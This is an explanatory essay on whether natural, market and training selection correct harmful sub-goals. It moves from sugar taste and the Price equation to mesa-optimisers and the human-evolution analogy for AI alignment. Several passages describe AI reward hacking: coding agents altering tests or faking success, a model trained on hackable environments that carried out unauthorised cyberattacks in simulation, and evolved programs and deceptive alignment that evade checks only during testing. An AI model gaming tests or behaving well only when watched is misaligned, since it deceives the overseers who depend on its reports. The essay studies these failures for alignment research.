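# Whether selection pressure corrects misaligned sub-goals in optimising processes

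## What it means for selection to correct a sub-goal

A selection process keeps, copies or strengthens some variants rather than others according to a score. Examples include natural selection, neural network training and competition among firms. The products of these processes often pursue aims of their own, called sub-goals. Animals have appetites, trained AI systems can acquire objectives that nobody specified, and firms pursue targets. Pursuing a sub-goal can lower the score that determines whether its owner survives.

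It seems that selection should remove a harmful sub-goal. An animal whose appetite harms it leaves fewer young than its neighbours, and a firm with a foolish target loses money to a rival without one, so after enough rounds the harmful aim should disappear. Economists have long defended the assumption that firms maximise profit on similar grounds. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024), a paper on why measures go wrong once people or processes optimise them, lists natural selection and market selection among the forces that limit such failures.

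The intuition is sound as far as it goes, but it is ambiguous in two ways. First, a sub-goal can harm the score or harm what the score was meant to represent, and selection acts only on harm to the score. Second, when the harm stops appearing, the sub-goal may be gone, or it may still be present but no longer expressed.

### A taste for sugar and a test to pass

Most newborn mammals, including humans, prefer sweet tastes. *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits* (2025), a twin study, cites babies' facial expressions and sucking as evidence. *The Human Sweet Tooth* (2006) gives the usual explanation that sugar carries calories and sweet things are rarely poisonous. An animal that ate whatever tasted sweet therefore generally ate well, without knowing anything about calories or poisons. One exception is antifreeze, which is sweet but deadly and accounts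 for a large proportion of accidental poisoning deaths in dogs.

Refined sugar is the important exception for humans. According to *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* (2026), a taste for sugar that helped people when ripe fruit was scarce now leads them to overeat, which results in obesity and diabetes. Only 9% of children and 19% of adults in the UK keep within the official recommendation for free sugars. However, *Is eating behavior manipulated by the gastrointestinal microbiota?* argues that ancestral scarcity cannot by itself explain unhealthy eating. Dietary guidelines also concern health, whereas natural selection depends on how many descendants people leave. The figures therefore show that the taste no longer promotes good nutrition, but not that it causes people to have fewer children.

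The other example is a coding agent, which is a language model plus software that lets it read files, edit them and run commands. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, describes how developers train one. They take a real software project as it stood before a bug was fixed, give the agent the bug report, and afterwards run hidden tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. Passing earns reward, the number that determines which behaviour training strengthens. The developers want a correct fix, which the tests only approximate. An agent can also pass by deleting or altering tests, by writing code that handles only the tested inputs, or by making the program exit early with a success signal. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists a milder example, "visible-test overfitting", in which the agent shapes its code around the names, sample inputs or expected outputs in tests it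 can read.

This also applies to systems other than language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of laboratory anecdotes, describes GenProg, a system that repaired faulty programs by breeding variants of them and favouring those that passed more tests. Researchers gave it a broken sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg bred a program that passed by always returning an empty list, which contains nothing out of order.

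### The score, and what people want from it

The selected measure is the quantity that decides what a process keeps. In natural selection it is fitness, roughly an organism's success in leaving descendants that carry its genes. In reinforcement learning, the kind of training just described, it is reward, and in a market it is profit. The intended goal is what a designer or user wants the process to achieve. Horse breeders and people who train coding agents have such a goal, but natural selection does not. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* likewise distinguishes breeding towards a researcher's target from open-ended evolution, which has no target, and the forum essay *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* makes the point in its title.

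A proxy is a quantity pursued or measured in place of another with which it has been correlated. Proxies can occur in the goals of whatever is being selected or in the measure used to select it. For example, an animal has an appetite for sweetness, which is a proxy for nutrition, while a trainer scores code by whether it passes tests, which is a proxy for whether it works.

There can therefore be a mismatch between a sub-goal and the selected measure, or between that measure and the intended goal. The sweet tooth is an example of the first, if it does lower fitness. GenProg's empty-list program is a pure example of the second, because it scored perfectly on the measure but was useless. "Misaligned" could refer to either mismatch, so it helps to specify each time whether a sub-goal lowers the score or gets in the way of what people wanted.

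Gui defines reward hacking as earning high reward without completing the intended task. It need not involve cunning. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports an agent that wrote all seven tests a task asked for, but put them in a new file when the grading rubric required an existing one, and still got credit. The paper treats the case as a problem with how the task was specified or graded, having found too little evidence of deliberate exploitation to call it hacking. That distinction makes no difference in training because, as Gui notes, training reinforces behaviour that earns reward without completing the intended task just as it reinforces a real solution.

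### How each process keeps and discards

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who reduces evolution to three conditions: replication, variation, and differences in fitness. In animals, genes vary, reproduction copies them, and they are discarded when an animal dies early or fails to breed. A taste for sugar is not selected separately, but spreads or dwindles with the animals that have it, along with their other traits.

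Training a neural network repeatedly edits one network instead of selecting among a population of this sort. A network is a very large set of numbers, its parameters. The usual training algorithm works out which small change to each parameter would improve the score, makes all those changes, and repeats. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) stress in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that this method is local, meaning that it adjusts each parameter given the current state of all the others. In reinforcement learning, the variation comes from the network's own attempts at a task, and attempts that earn more reward become more likely next time. A bad sub-goal therefore changes if some small edit to it raises the score, not because a network with a better sub-goal outcompetes it. If the sub-goal makes no difference to the score, there is little pressure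 on it to change in either direction.

In a market the variants are products, prices and ways of running a business. Profit pays for expansion, and persistent losses end in closure. Rivals copy each other imperfectly, imitating what they can observe and guessing the rest. A firm can also change any of these variants while it operates, unlike an animal, which cannot change its genes. Whether a market has an intended goal depends on whose view one takes. John and colleagues treat profit as a proxy for prosperity and wellbeing, while a shareholder may want only the profit.

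### Mesa-optimisers and inner alignment

AI researchers have their own names for the two gaps, and most of them come from Hubinger and colleagues. They define an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap is not an optimiser, because it keeps water in the bottle without searching for anything, but the person who designed it was one. A training algorithm is also an optimiser, since it searches for good parameters. If the network it produces also runs a search, for instance by comparing plans, Hubinger and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" being their opposite of "meta") and its objective the mesa-objective. The inner alignment problem is making the mesa-objective match the score used in training, and the outer alignment problem is making that score match what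 the programmers want. Researchers still disagree about where the boundary between the two problems lies, as the discussion under *Formal inner alignment prospectus* shows.

A mesa-objective is one kind of sub-goal, but many sub-goals involve no search, and a baby's liking for sugar is probably one of them. Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as an example, in which natural selection is the outer optimiser and human brains are mesa-optimisers that may decide against having children. They warn that the comparison is only an "evocative analogy" and would not stand up to intense scrutiny.

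A forum version of one chapter, *The Inner Alignment Problem*, by evhub, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) (evhub is Hubinger's user name), writes the relation down:

θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ is the network's parameters and π_θ is the behaviour they produce. O_base is the training score, O_mesa is the network's own objective, E is an average over situations, and "argmax" means the choice that maximises what follows. The right-hand part describes a network that does whatever best serves its own objective, which is an idealisation because real networks make mistakes. The left-hand part describes training as picking the parameters whose behaviour scores best. So the network's objective affects the outcome only through behaviour, and the intended goal does not appear in the formula.

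Selection can fail to correct even a mismatch between a network's objective and what the score rewards. In an example from the same chapter, pressing a button always lights a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else lights it. Reward depends on the lamp. A network that maximises button presses and one that maximises lamplight will behave identically and earn the same reward, so selecting on the score cannot favour either. Hubinger argued in an interview on the podcast AXRP that the outcome depends on the training method's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to produce some kinds of network rather than others. The score would distinguish the two objectives if training included a broken button.

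Selection, then, can at most bring a sub-goal into line with the selected measure. It cannot bring the measure into line with what anybody wants, and it may make matters worse. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, ran something close to a test of this at the AI company Anthropic. They trained a large model on 80 environments they knew were open to reward hacking. The trained model took harmful actions in simulations to get a high score, and its written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader. Where there was no clear grader, it appeared aligned. Its actions in the simulations included unauthorised cyberattacks, which the starting version never carried out. If the researchers are right that the model seeks reward, its goal had become the score itself. That is close to success at inner alignment, but the outcome was bad because the score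 was a bad measure. The researchers left the loopholes in on purpose, so the experiment shows that this can happen but is weaker evidence of how often it does.

When the gap between measure and intention closes, it is usually because people have changed the measure. GenProg's users rewrote their tests or banned certain behaviours, and eventually got working programs. In a September 2026 assessment of its own cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic describes renewed efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward misbehaviour, and says that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance. Competition can also push designers to improve the measure, since a company that sells broken code may lose customers. But competition is itself a selection process that selects for profit, which also differs from what people want. Optimising a proxy harder without changing it tends to make it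 a worse guide to what people want, which economists call Goodhart's law.

### Gone, changed or merely hidden

People use "correction" for at least three different outcomes, and sugar happens to supply examples of two.

A sub-goal can disappear. Domestic cats do not prefer sugar and may be unable to taste it, which *Pseudogenization of a Sweet-Receptor Gene Accounts for Cats' Indifference toward Sugar* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2005) traces to a broken receptor gene. *Diversity and evolution of the vertebrate chemoreceptor gene repertoire* (2024) found that 63 of 117 carnivorous mammal species lack one part of the sweet receptor, and that the loss happened 17 separate times on carnivore branches of the family tree, compared with six on herbivore branches and two on omnivore branches. The link with diet looks solid, but it does not show that liking sugar ever harmed these animals, because the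 taste could have decayed in the same way if it had simply stopped being useful.

A sub-goal can also change so that it tracks the measure again. Pest controllers put glucose in poisoned cockroach bait, and some German cockroach populations evolved an aversion to glucose. *Exploring and Mitigating Insecticide Resistance in Urban Pests* (2026) explains that glucose came to taste bitter to them instead of sweet. As a side effect, averse females were repelled by the sugary secretions that males use in courtship, and the blend of sugars in those secretions has since shifted to compensate. The change also depends on the poison being there. Jensen, Wada-Katsumata and colleagues (2017), in *Persistence of a sugar-rejecting cockroach genotype under various dietary regimes*, mixed averse and ordinary cockroaches in 48 caged populations on four diets without bait. After a year, the ordinary type had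 become more common on all four diets.

Selection can also remove a behaviour only where it is being measured. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes a study in which Charles Ofria bred digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and tried to stop them from evolving to copy faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, timed the mutant in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed flat for a while and then began to climb. Ofria found that the test always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to halt on exactly those inputs, so they looked dead in the test but thrived outside it. When he randomised the inputs, organisms evolved that performed the tasks responsible for faster copying only some of the time, and a fair share still passed the test. He finally solved the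 problem by tracking copying rates down each line of descent and eliminating, in real time, any organism that copied faster than its ancestors.

In that population, the mutants that got through were those that happened to stall during testing. Nothing in the population planned ahead. Hubinger and colleagues describe a version that would involve planning, called deceptive alignment, in which a network behaves well during training to avoid being modified.

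A sub-goal is corrected only if it disappears or changes. Suppression leaves it in place, yet the score may be identical in all three cases. Suppose a coding agent tends to tailor its code to the tests it can read, and its developers add a check that penalises this. The agent then stops doing it on every checked task. It may have lost the habit, it may now aim at code that works, or it may still tailor its code where the check does not run. To find out which, the developers need evidence other than the score, and ordinary behavioural tests may not be enough. Qi and colleagues report that such tests made it very hard to tell that their reward-seeking model was misaligned, and they call for methods that examine a network's internals.

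Humans still like sugar, but some like it more than others. *Understanding the determinants of sweet taste liking* cites twin studies that estimate the inherited share of this variation at 27% in an American group and 41% in a Finnish one. That is enough inherited variation for natural selection to weaken the liking, provided that people who like sugar more have fewer descendants.

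## How fast selection removes a costly trait, and what stops it

Suppose that people who like sugar more have fewer descendants. How fast the liking weakens then depends on how many fewer they have and how closely children resemble their parents. The Price equation combines these two influences. George Price set out the approach in *Selection and Covariance* (1970) as a mathematical treatment of selection in general, so it covers firms and computer programs as well as animals, if we can trace each later item to an earlier one.

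### The Price equation

The derivation is short, and Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, gives it in full. Sort a population into types and number them. Type i makes up a share q_i of the population and has a trait value z_i, such as the strength of its liking for sugar. Its fitness w_i is the number of offspring it leaves, and w̄ is the average fitness of the whole population. In the next generation, the share descended from type i is

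q_i′ = q_i w_i / w̄

These descendants have an average trait value z_i′, which can differ from z_i because copying is imperfect. The change in the population's average trait is the new average minus the old one:

Δz̄ = Σ q_i′ z_i′ − Σ q_i z_i

Adding and subtracting Σ q_i′ z_i splits this into two parts:

Δz̄ = Σ (q_i′ − q_i) z_i + Σ q_i′ (z_i′ − z_i)

The first sum is the change that would occur if all offspring were exactly like their parents and only the shares of the types changed. The second is the average difference between offspring and parents, in which parents with more offspring count for more. In statistical notation the equation becomes

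Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here E is an average over the population. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring and negative if they tend to leave fewer. So the change in a trait's average equals its covariance with relative fitness, plus the change that occurs in copying, though Frank points out that this second term includes everything the first leaves out, such as mutation or a new source of food. One can also apply the equation again inside the second term to study individuals within groups.

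Now take a sub-goal that an animal either has or lacks. Let z be 1 for carriers and 0 for everyone else, so that the average of z is the carriers' share, p. If carriers leave 1 − s offspring for every one that a non-carrier leaves, then s is the cost of the sub-goal and the selection term is

−s p(1 − p) / (1 − sp)

This term is zero when every animal has the sub-goal, because p(1 − p) is then zero. Selection then cannot remove the sub-goal, however harmful it is. The term is also zero when s is zero, as with the button-pressing and lamp-seeking networks in the previous section.

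The difference must also be inherited. If offspring develop the sub-goal equally often whatever their parents were like, the copying term cancels the selection term and the sub-goal stays as common as before. Most traits are partly inherited. The twin studies of sweet liking put the inherited share at 27% and 41%. If the same fraction of a difference between parents reappears in their children, selection that would lower average liking by one point under perfect copying lowers it by about 0.27 to 0.41 points.

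The covariance reflects how well carriers do overall, not only the effect of the trait itself. If animals with a harmful appetite happen to be better at escaping predators, the covariance can be positive and the appetite will spread.

Critics have dismissed the equation as empty. Nowak and Highfield, in a book quoted by Frank, call it "the mathematical equivalent of a tautology". Frank replies that he had called it a mathematical tautology himself, and that much of mathematics consists of writing the same thing in a more useful form. Both sides have a point. The equation is true of any population, so it cannot show that a particular sub-goal will disappear. Predicting that requires figures for how much the sub-goal reduces fitness and for the copying errors, and some reason to think that they will stay the same over many generations.

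### Fisher's theorem

Fitness is itself a trait, so it can take the place of z. Suppose also that copying is perfect. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance, which measures how widely the values are spread, and so

Δw̄ = Var(w)/w̄ ≥ 0

Before turning to AI systems that design their own successors, Harris (2026) shows in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* that average fitness never falls and keeps rising until only the fittest of the original types remain. This result is a simple version of the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930 and compared to the second law of thermodynamics. The result is probably the best mathematical support for the idea that selection corrects harmful aims.

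It offers less support than it seems to. The fittest of the original types may still have the harmful sub-goal. Mutation also brings back the second term, which usually lowers the average because most mutations reduce fitness.

Changes in the environment can also offset the gains from selection. *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear* (Price, 1972) showed that Fisher's own version of the theorem covers only the part of the change in fitness due to natural selection, which he restricted to the separate, additive effects of genes becoming more or less common. He counted everything else as a change in the environment, including the climate, other species, crowding and even the way genes affect one another. Selection therefore adapts a species to the conditions of a moment ago. Those conditions keep changing, partly because of selection itself, and Price concluded that average fitness is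 about as likely to fall as to rise. This is consistent with Fisher's view that no species can keep growing faster and faster without overrunning the earth.

Some biologists have questioned the value of a theorem about only part of the change. Grafen defends it in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, arguing that the intuition behind it is sound and simple but poorly explained. Even so, the theorem concerns the direction in which selection pushes a population, and where the population ends up also depends on the other forces.

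### How long removal takes

Suppose that half of a population has a harmful sub-goal and that carriers leave 99 offspring for every 100 that non-carriers leave. Copying is perfect. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then shrinks by 1% each generation, from 1:1 at the start to 1:99 when carriers make up 1% of the population. The number of generations this takes is

t = ln(99) / −ln(0.99) ≈ 457

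At 25 years a generation, that is more than 11,000 years for humans. If carriers' relative fitness is 0.9999 instead of 0.99, the same fall takes about 46,000 generations, or more than a million years.

Removal also slows as the trait becomes rare. In the first example, carriers' share of the population falls by about a quarter of a percentage point per generation when it is 50%, but by only about a hundredth of a point when it is 1%. Getting from 1% to 0.01% takes nearly 460 more generations.

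Selection can remove a trait much faster when the trait reduces fitness more and better variants keep appearing. *Mechanisms Causing Rapid and Parallel Losses of Ribose Catabolism in Evolving Populations* (Cooper, Schneider and colleagues, 2001) reports that twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, evolving in the laboratory on glucose, all lost the ability to feed on another sugar, ribose, within 2,000 generations. Mutations destroyed that ability unusually often, and on glucose the bacteria that lacked it outcompeted those that still had it. The same conditions apply to removing a sub-goal, although an unused digestive ability is not quite a sub-goal.

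Mutation can also work in the other direction, by recreating what selection removes. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011), an earlier paper in Frank's series, describes the outcome as a balance between improvement by selection and decay in transmission. Suppose that the sub-goal costs 1% as before, but one in every thousand offspring of non-carriers develops it anyway. Write u for this rate of 0.001, and assume that carriers always have carrier offspring. The two terms of the Price equation cancel when

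p = u/s = 0.001/0.01 = 10%

So a tenth of the population carries the harmful sub-goal indefinitely, even though selection keeps acting against it. If the sub-goal reduced its carriers' fitness by 10%, the share would be 1%. A low but steady share of carriers is therefore poor evidence that a sub-goal is harmless, or that selection will soon eliminate it.

### Chance in small populations

These calculations treat the population as infinite. In a real one, luck also affects who leaves offspring, and biologists call the resulting random changes genetic drift. Drift matters most when a variant is new and exists in a single copy. Malécot and Kimura worked out the chance that such a variant eventually takes over the whole population. Joshi, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context*, give the formula for organisms with one copy of each gene:

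φ ≈ (1 − e^(−2N_e s/N)) / (1 − e^(−2N_e s))

N is the number of individuals. N_e, the effective population size, is the size of an idealised population in which drift would be equally strong. It is almost always smaller than N. In this formula, s is the new variant's advantage, which is negative if the variant does worse than the rest.

Suppose every animal in a large population has a harmful sub-goal, until one is born without it and gains a 1% advantage (s = 0.01). If the effective population size N_e equals the actual size N, the chance that its descendants take over is roughly 2s, or 2%. The other 98% of the time the improvement dies out, usually within a few generations. So animals without the sub-goal have to arise independently about fifty times, on average, before one lineage succeeds.

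A smaller advantage in a smaller population makes hardly any difference. With 1,000 animals and an advantage of 0.0001, a variant without the sub-goal takes over about 11 times in 10,000. A variant with no effect takes over 10 times in 10,000, and one with an equally small disadvantage still takes over about 9 times. In a population of a million, the better variant is 200 times as likely to take over as a neutral one, and the worse variant has practically no chance. When the size of the advantage or disadvantage, s, is below about 1/(2N_e), where N_e is the effective population size, selection barely affects the outcome, and harmful sub-goals can spread by chance.

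*Longevity and the drift barrier* applies the same reasoning to ageing. A mutation that kills an animal late in life does little to its number of offspring, since most animals have died of something else by then. The paper estimates the age beyond which such a mutation can spread as

x = b + ln(N_e)/μ

where b is the age of maturity and μ is the adult death rate from outside causes. With a death rate of 0.5 a year and an effective population of 10,000, that age comes about 18 years after maturity. Making the population a hundred times larger adds only about nine years. An appetite that does its damage in old age may therefore escape selection even in a very large population.

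The formula for φ assumes a constant population size. Joshi and colleagues examined variants that change it, for example by releasing something that helps every individual find food. In their model, a beneficial variant that enlarges the population as it spreads can be much more likely to take over than its own advantage alone would make it. The growth matters most in the first few generations, when it protects the variant from being lost by chance.

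### When copying errors favour the worse variant

If u is greater than s, the balance p = u/s gives a share above 100%, which means that the sub-goal spreads to the whole population. Suppose that the sub-goal reduces a carrier's number of offspring by only 0.01% (s = 0.0001) but appears in one in every thousand offspring of non-carriers (u = 0.001). For every offspring that a non-carrier has, an average of 0.999 lack the sub-goal, while a carrier has 0.9999 offspring, all of them carriers. Carriers therefore replace non-carriers, even though each carrier has slightly fewer offspring.

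This is a small example of the error threshold, which the chemist Manfred Eigen described in 1971 when he modelled molecules that copy themselves. Suppose that the best sequence has L letters and is copied at rate A, while all its mutants are copied at a lower rate, B. Each letter has a chance q of being copied correctly, so the chance of a perfect copy is q^L. The best sequence survives only if A q^L is greater than B, which puts the threshold at

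q_c = (B/A)^(1/L)

With A at 10 and B at 2, a 20-letter sequence needs about 92.3% copying accuracy per letter, and a 1,000-letter sequence needs about 99.84%. This leads to Eigen's paradox: the first self-copying molecules could not have been long enough to encode the machinery for accurate copying, because long molecules could not survive without that machinery.

Tejero, Marín and Montero (2011) argue in *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* that selection still operates beyond the error threshold but favours the mutants, contrary to the common description of the threshold as the point at which mutation overpowers selection. They calculated the mutants' advantage over the best sequence, counting both the speed of copying and the chance of copying correctly, and found that it is zero at the threshold and positive beyond it. Their simplest model treats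 all the mutants as one group and assumes that none mutates back. They also note that researchers use "error catastrophe" for several different things, and that a threshold appears only if some mutants tolerate errors well enough.

More generally, a variant that reproduces slowly but tolerates mutations can beat a faster one that mutations easily ruin. Biologists call this the survival of the flattest. The name comes from imagining fitness as the height of a landscape, in which nearby points are genetically similar. On a high, narrow peak most mutations lead to a steep drop, while on a low, broad one they make little difference. For peaks shaped like a bell curve, Harris gives the long-run growth rate as

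λ = f_max × [2 / (2 + r + √(r² + 4r))]^(d/2)

Here f_max is the fitness at the summit, d is the number of dimensions in which mutation can move, and r is the square of the ratio of the typical mutation's size to the peak's width. In two dimensions, a population on a peak with a summit of 2 and a width equal to the typical mutation's size has a long-run growth rate of 0.76. A population on a peak half as high but ten times as wide has a growth rate of 0.90, so it outcompetes the one on the higher peak.

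Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues (2007), in *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, compared two populations of vesicular stomatitis virus. They grew each from a single clone for about 100 generations in the same environment, and estimated the fitness of 1,000 clones from each population by measuring the holes that the viruses made in a layer of cells. Population A contained the fittest viruses but also a long tail of very unfit ones, while most of population B had middling fitness. A won in direct competition. The researchers then added 5-fluorouracil, a chemical that causes mutations, and B did steadily better against A as the dose rose, overtaking it at about 30 micrograms per millilitre. A second mutagen also improved B's performance relative to A.

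When the researchers sequenced both populations after treatment, B had more mutations than A, which suggests that B was not simply better at keeping the chemical out of its genes. In a separate experiment, they let mutations build up in 24 lines of each virus with as little selection as possible, and A lost more fitness. The average harmful mutation reduced A's fitness by an estimated 0.44, compared with 0.06 for B.

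These were only two populations of one virus, but *On the possible role of robustness in the evolution of infectious diseases* describes a similar result with viroids, tiny RNAs that infect plants. A fragile type won under normal conditions and a robust type won under ultraviolet light, which causes mutations. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* reports that lethal mutations became rarer in a population of small networks that copied themselves with many errors. But according to *Does Mutational Robustness Inhibit Extinction by Lethal Mutagenesis in Viral Populations?*, a virus cannot evolve enough robustness to survive if a drug pushes the mutation rate far above the critical level.

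A harmful sub-goal can survive in the same way. Animals without it may depend on a delicate arrangement of genes that mutations often break, while animals with it tolerate mutations better. In that case, selection will favour the sub-goal if the mutation rate is high enough and remove it if the rate is lower.

### When every small step is worse

Selection can also fail when copying is accurate and the population is large, because the population can get stuck at a local optimum. Every small change from that point lowers fitness, even if there is a higher peak elsewhere in the landscape. The two virus populations probably ended up at such points. They differed at 54 positions in their genomes, and neither gained average fitness over another 50 generations in the same environment. Without mutagens, B remained on the lower of the two peaks.

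A sub-goal can be at a local optimum if other traits have come to depend on it. The cockroaches in the previous section are a partial example, since losing the taste for glucose made courtship less successful until the males changed too. The change spread anyway because it helped cockroaches avoid poisoned bait, but a smaller benefit might not have been enough.

If a million asexual organisms all have a harmful sub-goal, and a single mutation that removes it occurs once in every million births, the mutation will appear about once a generation. If it gives a 5% advantage, roughly one in ten of these mutants will found a lineage that takes over, so the wait for a successful mutant is about ten generations.

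Suppose instead that removing the sub-goal takes two such mutations, and either one alone reduces fitness by 5%. By the formula u/s, the population contains about 20 organisms with each single mutation, or 40 in total. About once every 25,000 generations, one of them has an offspring with both mutations. Only a tenth of these double mutants succeed, so the wait is about 250,000 generations, even though the final advantage is the same as when one mutation is enough. Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, also moves by small steps, so it raises a similar question.

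Drift can move a small population off a fitness peak by chance, after which selection can take it up a different one. The geneticist Sewall Wright, who introduced the idea of the fitness landscape, built a theory of evolution on this possibility. *Wright’s adaptive landscape versus Fisher’s fundamental theorem* (2011) traces much of his long quarrel with Fisher to this idea. Both accepted that random fluctuations happen in small populations, but they disagreed about how much these contribute to adaptation. Drift can help a small population escape from a harmful sub-goal, but it can also leave the population with a new one.

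## Sub-goals that fitted an earlier environment: the case of human evolution

The previous section treated the cost of a sub-goal, s, as a fixed number. In practice a sub-goal costs its owner something only in circumstances where it leads to worse behaviour, and those circumstances may be rare or may not exist yet. Suppose that a sub-goal reduces the number of offspring by a fraction c in some situation, and that a fraction f of the population ever meets that situation. The average cost is then

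s = f × c

An appetite might halve the number of children of anyone who finds a particular food. If one person in a million finds it, the average reduction in fitness, s, is 0.0000005. In a population with an effective size of 10,000, selection hardly affects a trait that reduces fitness by less than about 0.00005, so the appetite could spread or vanish by chance. About one person in 10,000 would have to find the food before selection made much difference. If nobody has invented the food yet, s is zero and selection does not act against the appetite.

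Once the food is everywhere, the loss of fitness from the appetite jumps to one half, but people still have the genes of ancestors who never ate the food. Biologists call it evolutionary mismatch when a trait that did well in the environment where it evolved does badly in a new one. AI researchers call the change in circumstances distribution shift. Selection can act on the appetite from then on, but it starts from a population in which everyone may have it.

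### Appetites in place of calculation

Mismatch is possible because animals eat when they are hungry and mate because they want to, without working out what would maximise their fitness. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, points out that nobody before the 20th century had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness, which counts the gene copies an individual passes on through its own offspring and by helping relatives. People also have no instinctive revulsion at condoms, and they enjoy sex whether or not it could lead to conception.

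Biologists used to model animals as if they were maximising inclusive fitness. According to a comment on the forum essay *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, few of them took this literally, and in the late 1980s Leda Cosmides and John Tooby explicitly rejected it as a description of how animals and people decide. They proposed that the mind has many specialised adaptations, each responding to something that correlated with fitness, such as food, mates, territory or kin. This view is usually summarised by calling organisms adaptation-executors rather than fitness-maximisers.

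Hunger is a more practical guide than fitness for an animal deciding whether to eat. The animal feels hunger immediately, but it cannot observe how many grandchildren the meal will bring, and by the time they exist it is too late to learn from them. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a dialogue with a critic who uses the name TekhneMakre, the AI and neuroscience writer Jacob Cannell adds that a brain runs on only about 20 watts. He argues that with so little power, a complicated set of proxies will work better than any attempt to calculate fitness directly.

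Contraception is a clearer example of mismatch than sugar, because it directly affects how many children people have. Sexual desire once led to pregnancy often enough to be a good proxy for reproduction, but a couple with reliable contraception can satisfy the desire without having a child. Cannell notes in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that forerunners of the condom go back at least 5,000 years. But modern methods are far more reliable, and hundreds of millions of people use them.

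### Do people's goals show that alignment failed?

Some AI researchers see human evolution as a warning. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that humans acquired contraception and much other technology in a burst far faster than natural selection, which simultaneously broke many of the assumptions behind their "alignment" with fitness. Kaj Sotala quotes and disputes the passage in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength*, alternatively titled *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, calls the general pattern a "sharp left turn". He expects an AI's abilities to leap ahead in many areas at once, while whatever made it behave well in training fails to carry over. On this view, humans became clever enough to understand fitness and still did not adopt it as their goal. Hubinger and colleagues used the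 same comparison, but only as an illustration.

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares (So8res, 2022) asks readers to imagine that someone offers to replace their enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that calculates where food and safety are, and to adjust their attractiveness so that they lose no potential partners. A fitness maximiser would accept. He then imagines an offer to kill them and use their atoms to build something that spreads their genes as effectively as possible. Most people would find this abhorrent, including people who love their children.

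He thinks it should be uncontroversial that people trade fitness off against other things. He also makes a more disputed claim, that if an AI cared about goodness only the way people care about fitness, the future would not be very good. Similar goals tend to recommend similar actions in ordinary conditions but very different ones at the extremes. For example, a parent would probably still love a child who moved into a computer and no longer had a genome, even though the child would then do nothing to pass on the parent's genes.

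Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, doubts that the human case adds anything. The general argument is that goals which lead to the same behaviour in training receive the same score, so the score cannot be used to select between them, and this does not depend on the human example. Garfinkel also suggests that if people had cared only about spreading their genes, we should probably be more worried about AI. A mind that had picked one abstract quantity out of a messy evolutionary history and sacrificed everything else to it would indeed be an alarming precedent.

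Garfinkel finds human attitudes to killing somewhat reassuring. Among our ancestors, people who killed at random often died for it or became outcasts, but killing was sometimes advantageous, and by high estimates the average ancestor killed about 0.25 people. Yet most people today find it very hard to kill and will give up a lot to avoid it. This reluctance is weaker when the method is unlike anything in the ancestral environment, such as a drone strike rather than a rock, and Garfinkel gives the overall result a B−.

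Garfinkel is right that the general argument doesn't depend on humans, but the human case does show that a system can be intelligent enough to understand the measure it was selected for without adopting it as a goal. Biologists, for example, understand fitness very well but don't have noticeably more children than people in similar jobs.

### Whether fitness was ever the target

Sotala disputes the premise that evolution optimised humans for fitness at all. He imagines breeding 100 moths to be lighter in colour. The gene for lightness starts at 60% of the gene pool. He breeds all 36 light moths, 36 of the 48 intermediate ones and 8 of the 16 dark ones, which raises the gene's share to 67.5%. If each moth he breeds contributes 100 sex cells, every copy of the light gene leaves 45 copies on average and every copy of the dark gene leaves 32.5. These numbers are the genes' fitnesses, and they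 measure how strongly he favoured lightness. But he was breeding for lightness, and it would be odd to say that he was breeding for fitness.

The traits that natural selection favours keep changing. Peppered moths in England became darker when factories blackened the places where they rested, and lighter again when the pollution fell. Some bacteria evolve to make a toxin along with its antidote. Once all the survivors are immune, making the toxin wastes energy, so selection removes it. Making the antidote then wastes energy too, and once the bacteria have lost both, the toxin becomes an advantage again. Sotala concludes that people resemble a system trained for many different things at different times. People still want most of those things, including children, so he reads human history as weak evidence that an AI trained consistently for one thing would keep pursuing it.

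A commenter, leogao, gives the good reply that a breeder can pick a colour at random and breed moths of that colour, whereas in the wild the surroundings determine which colour survives better and so spreads. Survival and reproduction explain both changes in the English moths, but neither "select for dark" nor "select for light" explains both. It therefore seems reasonable to keep treating fitness as the selected measure.

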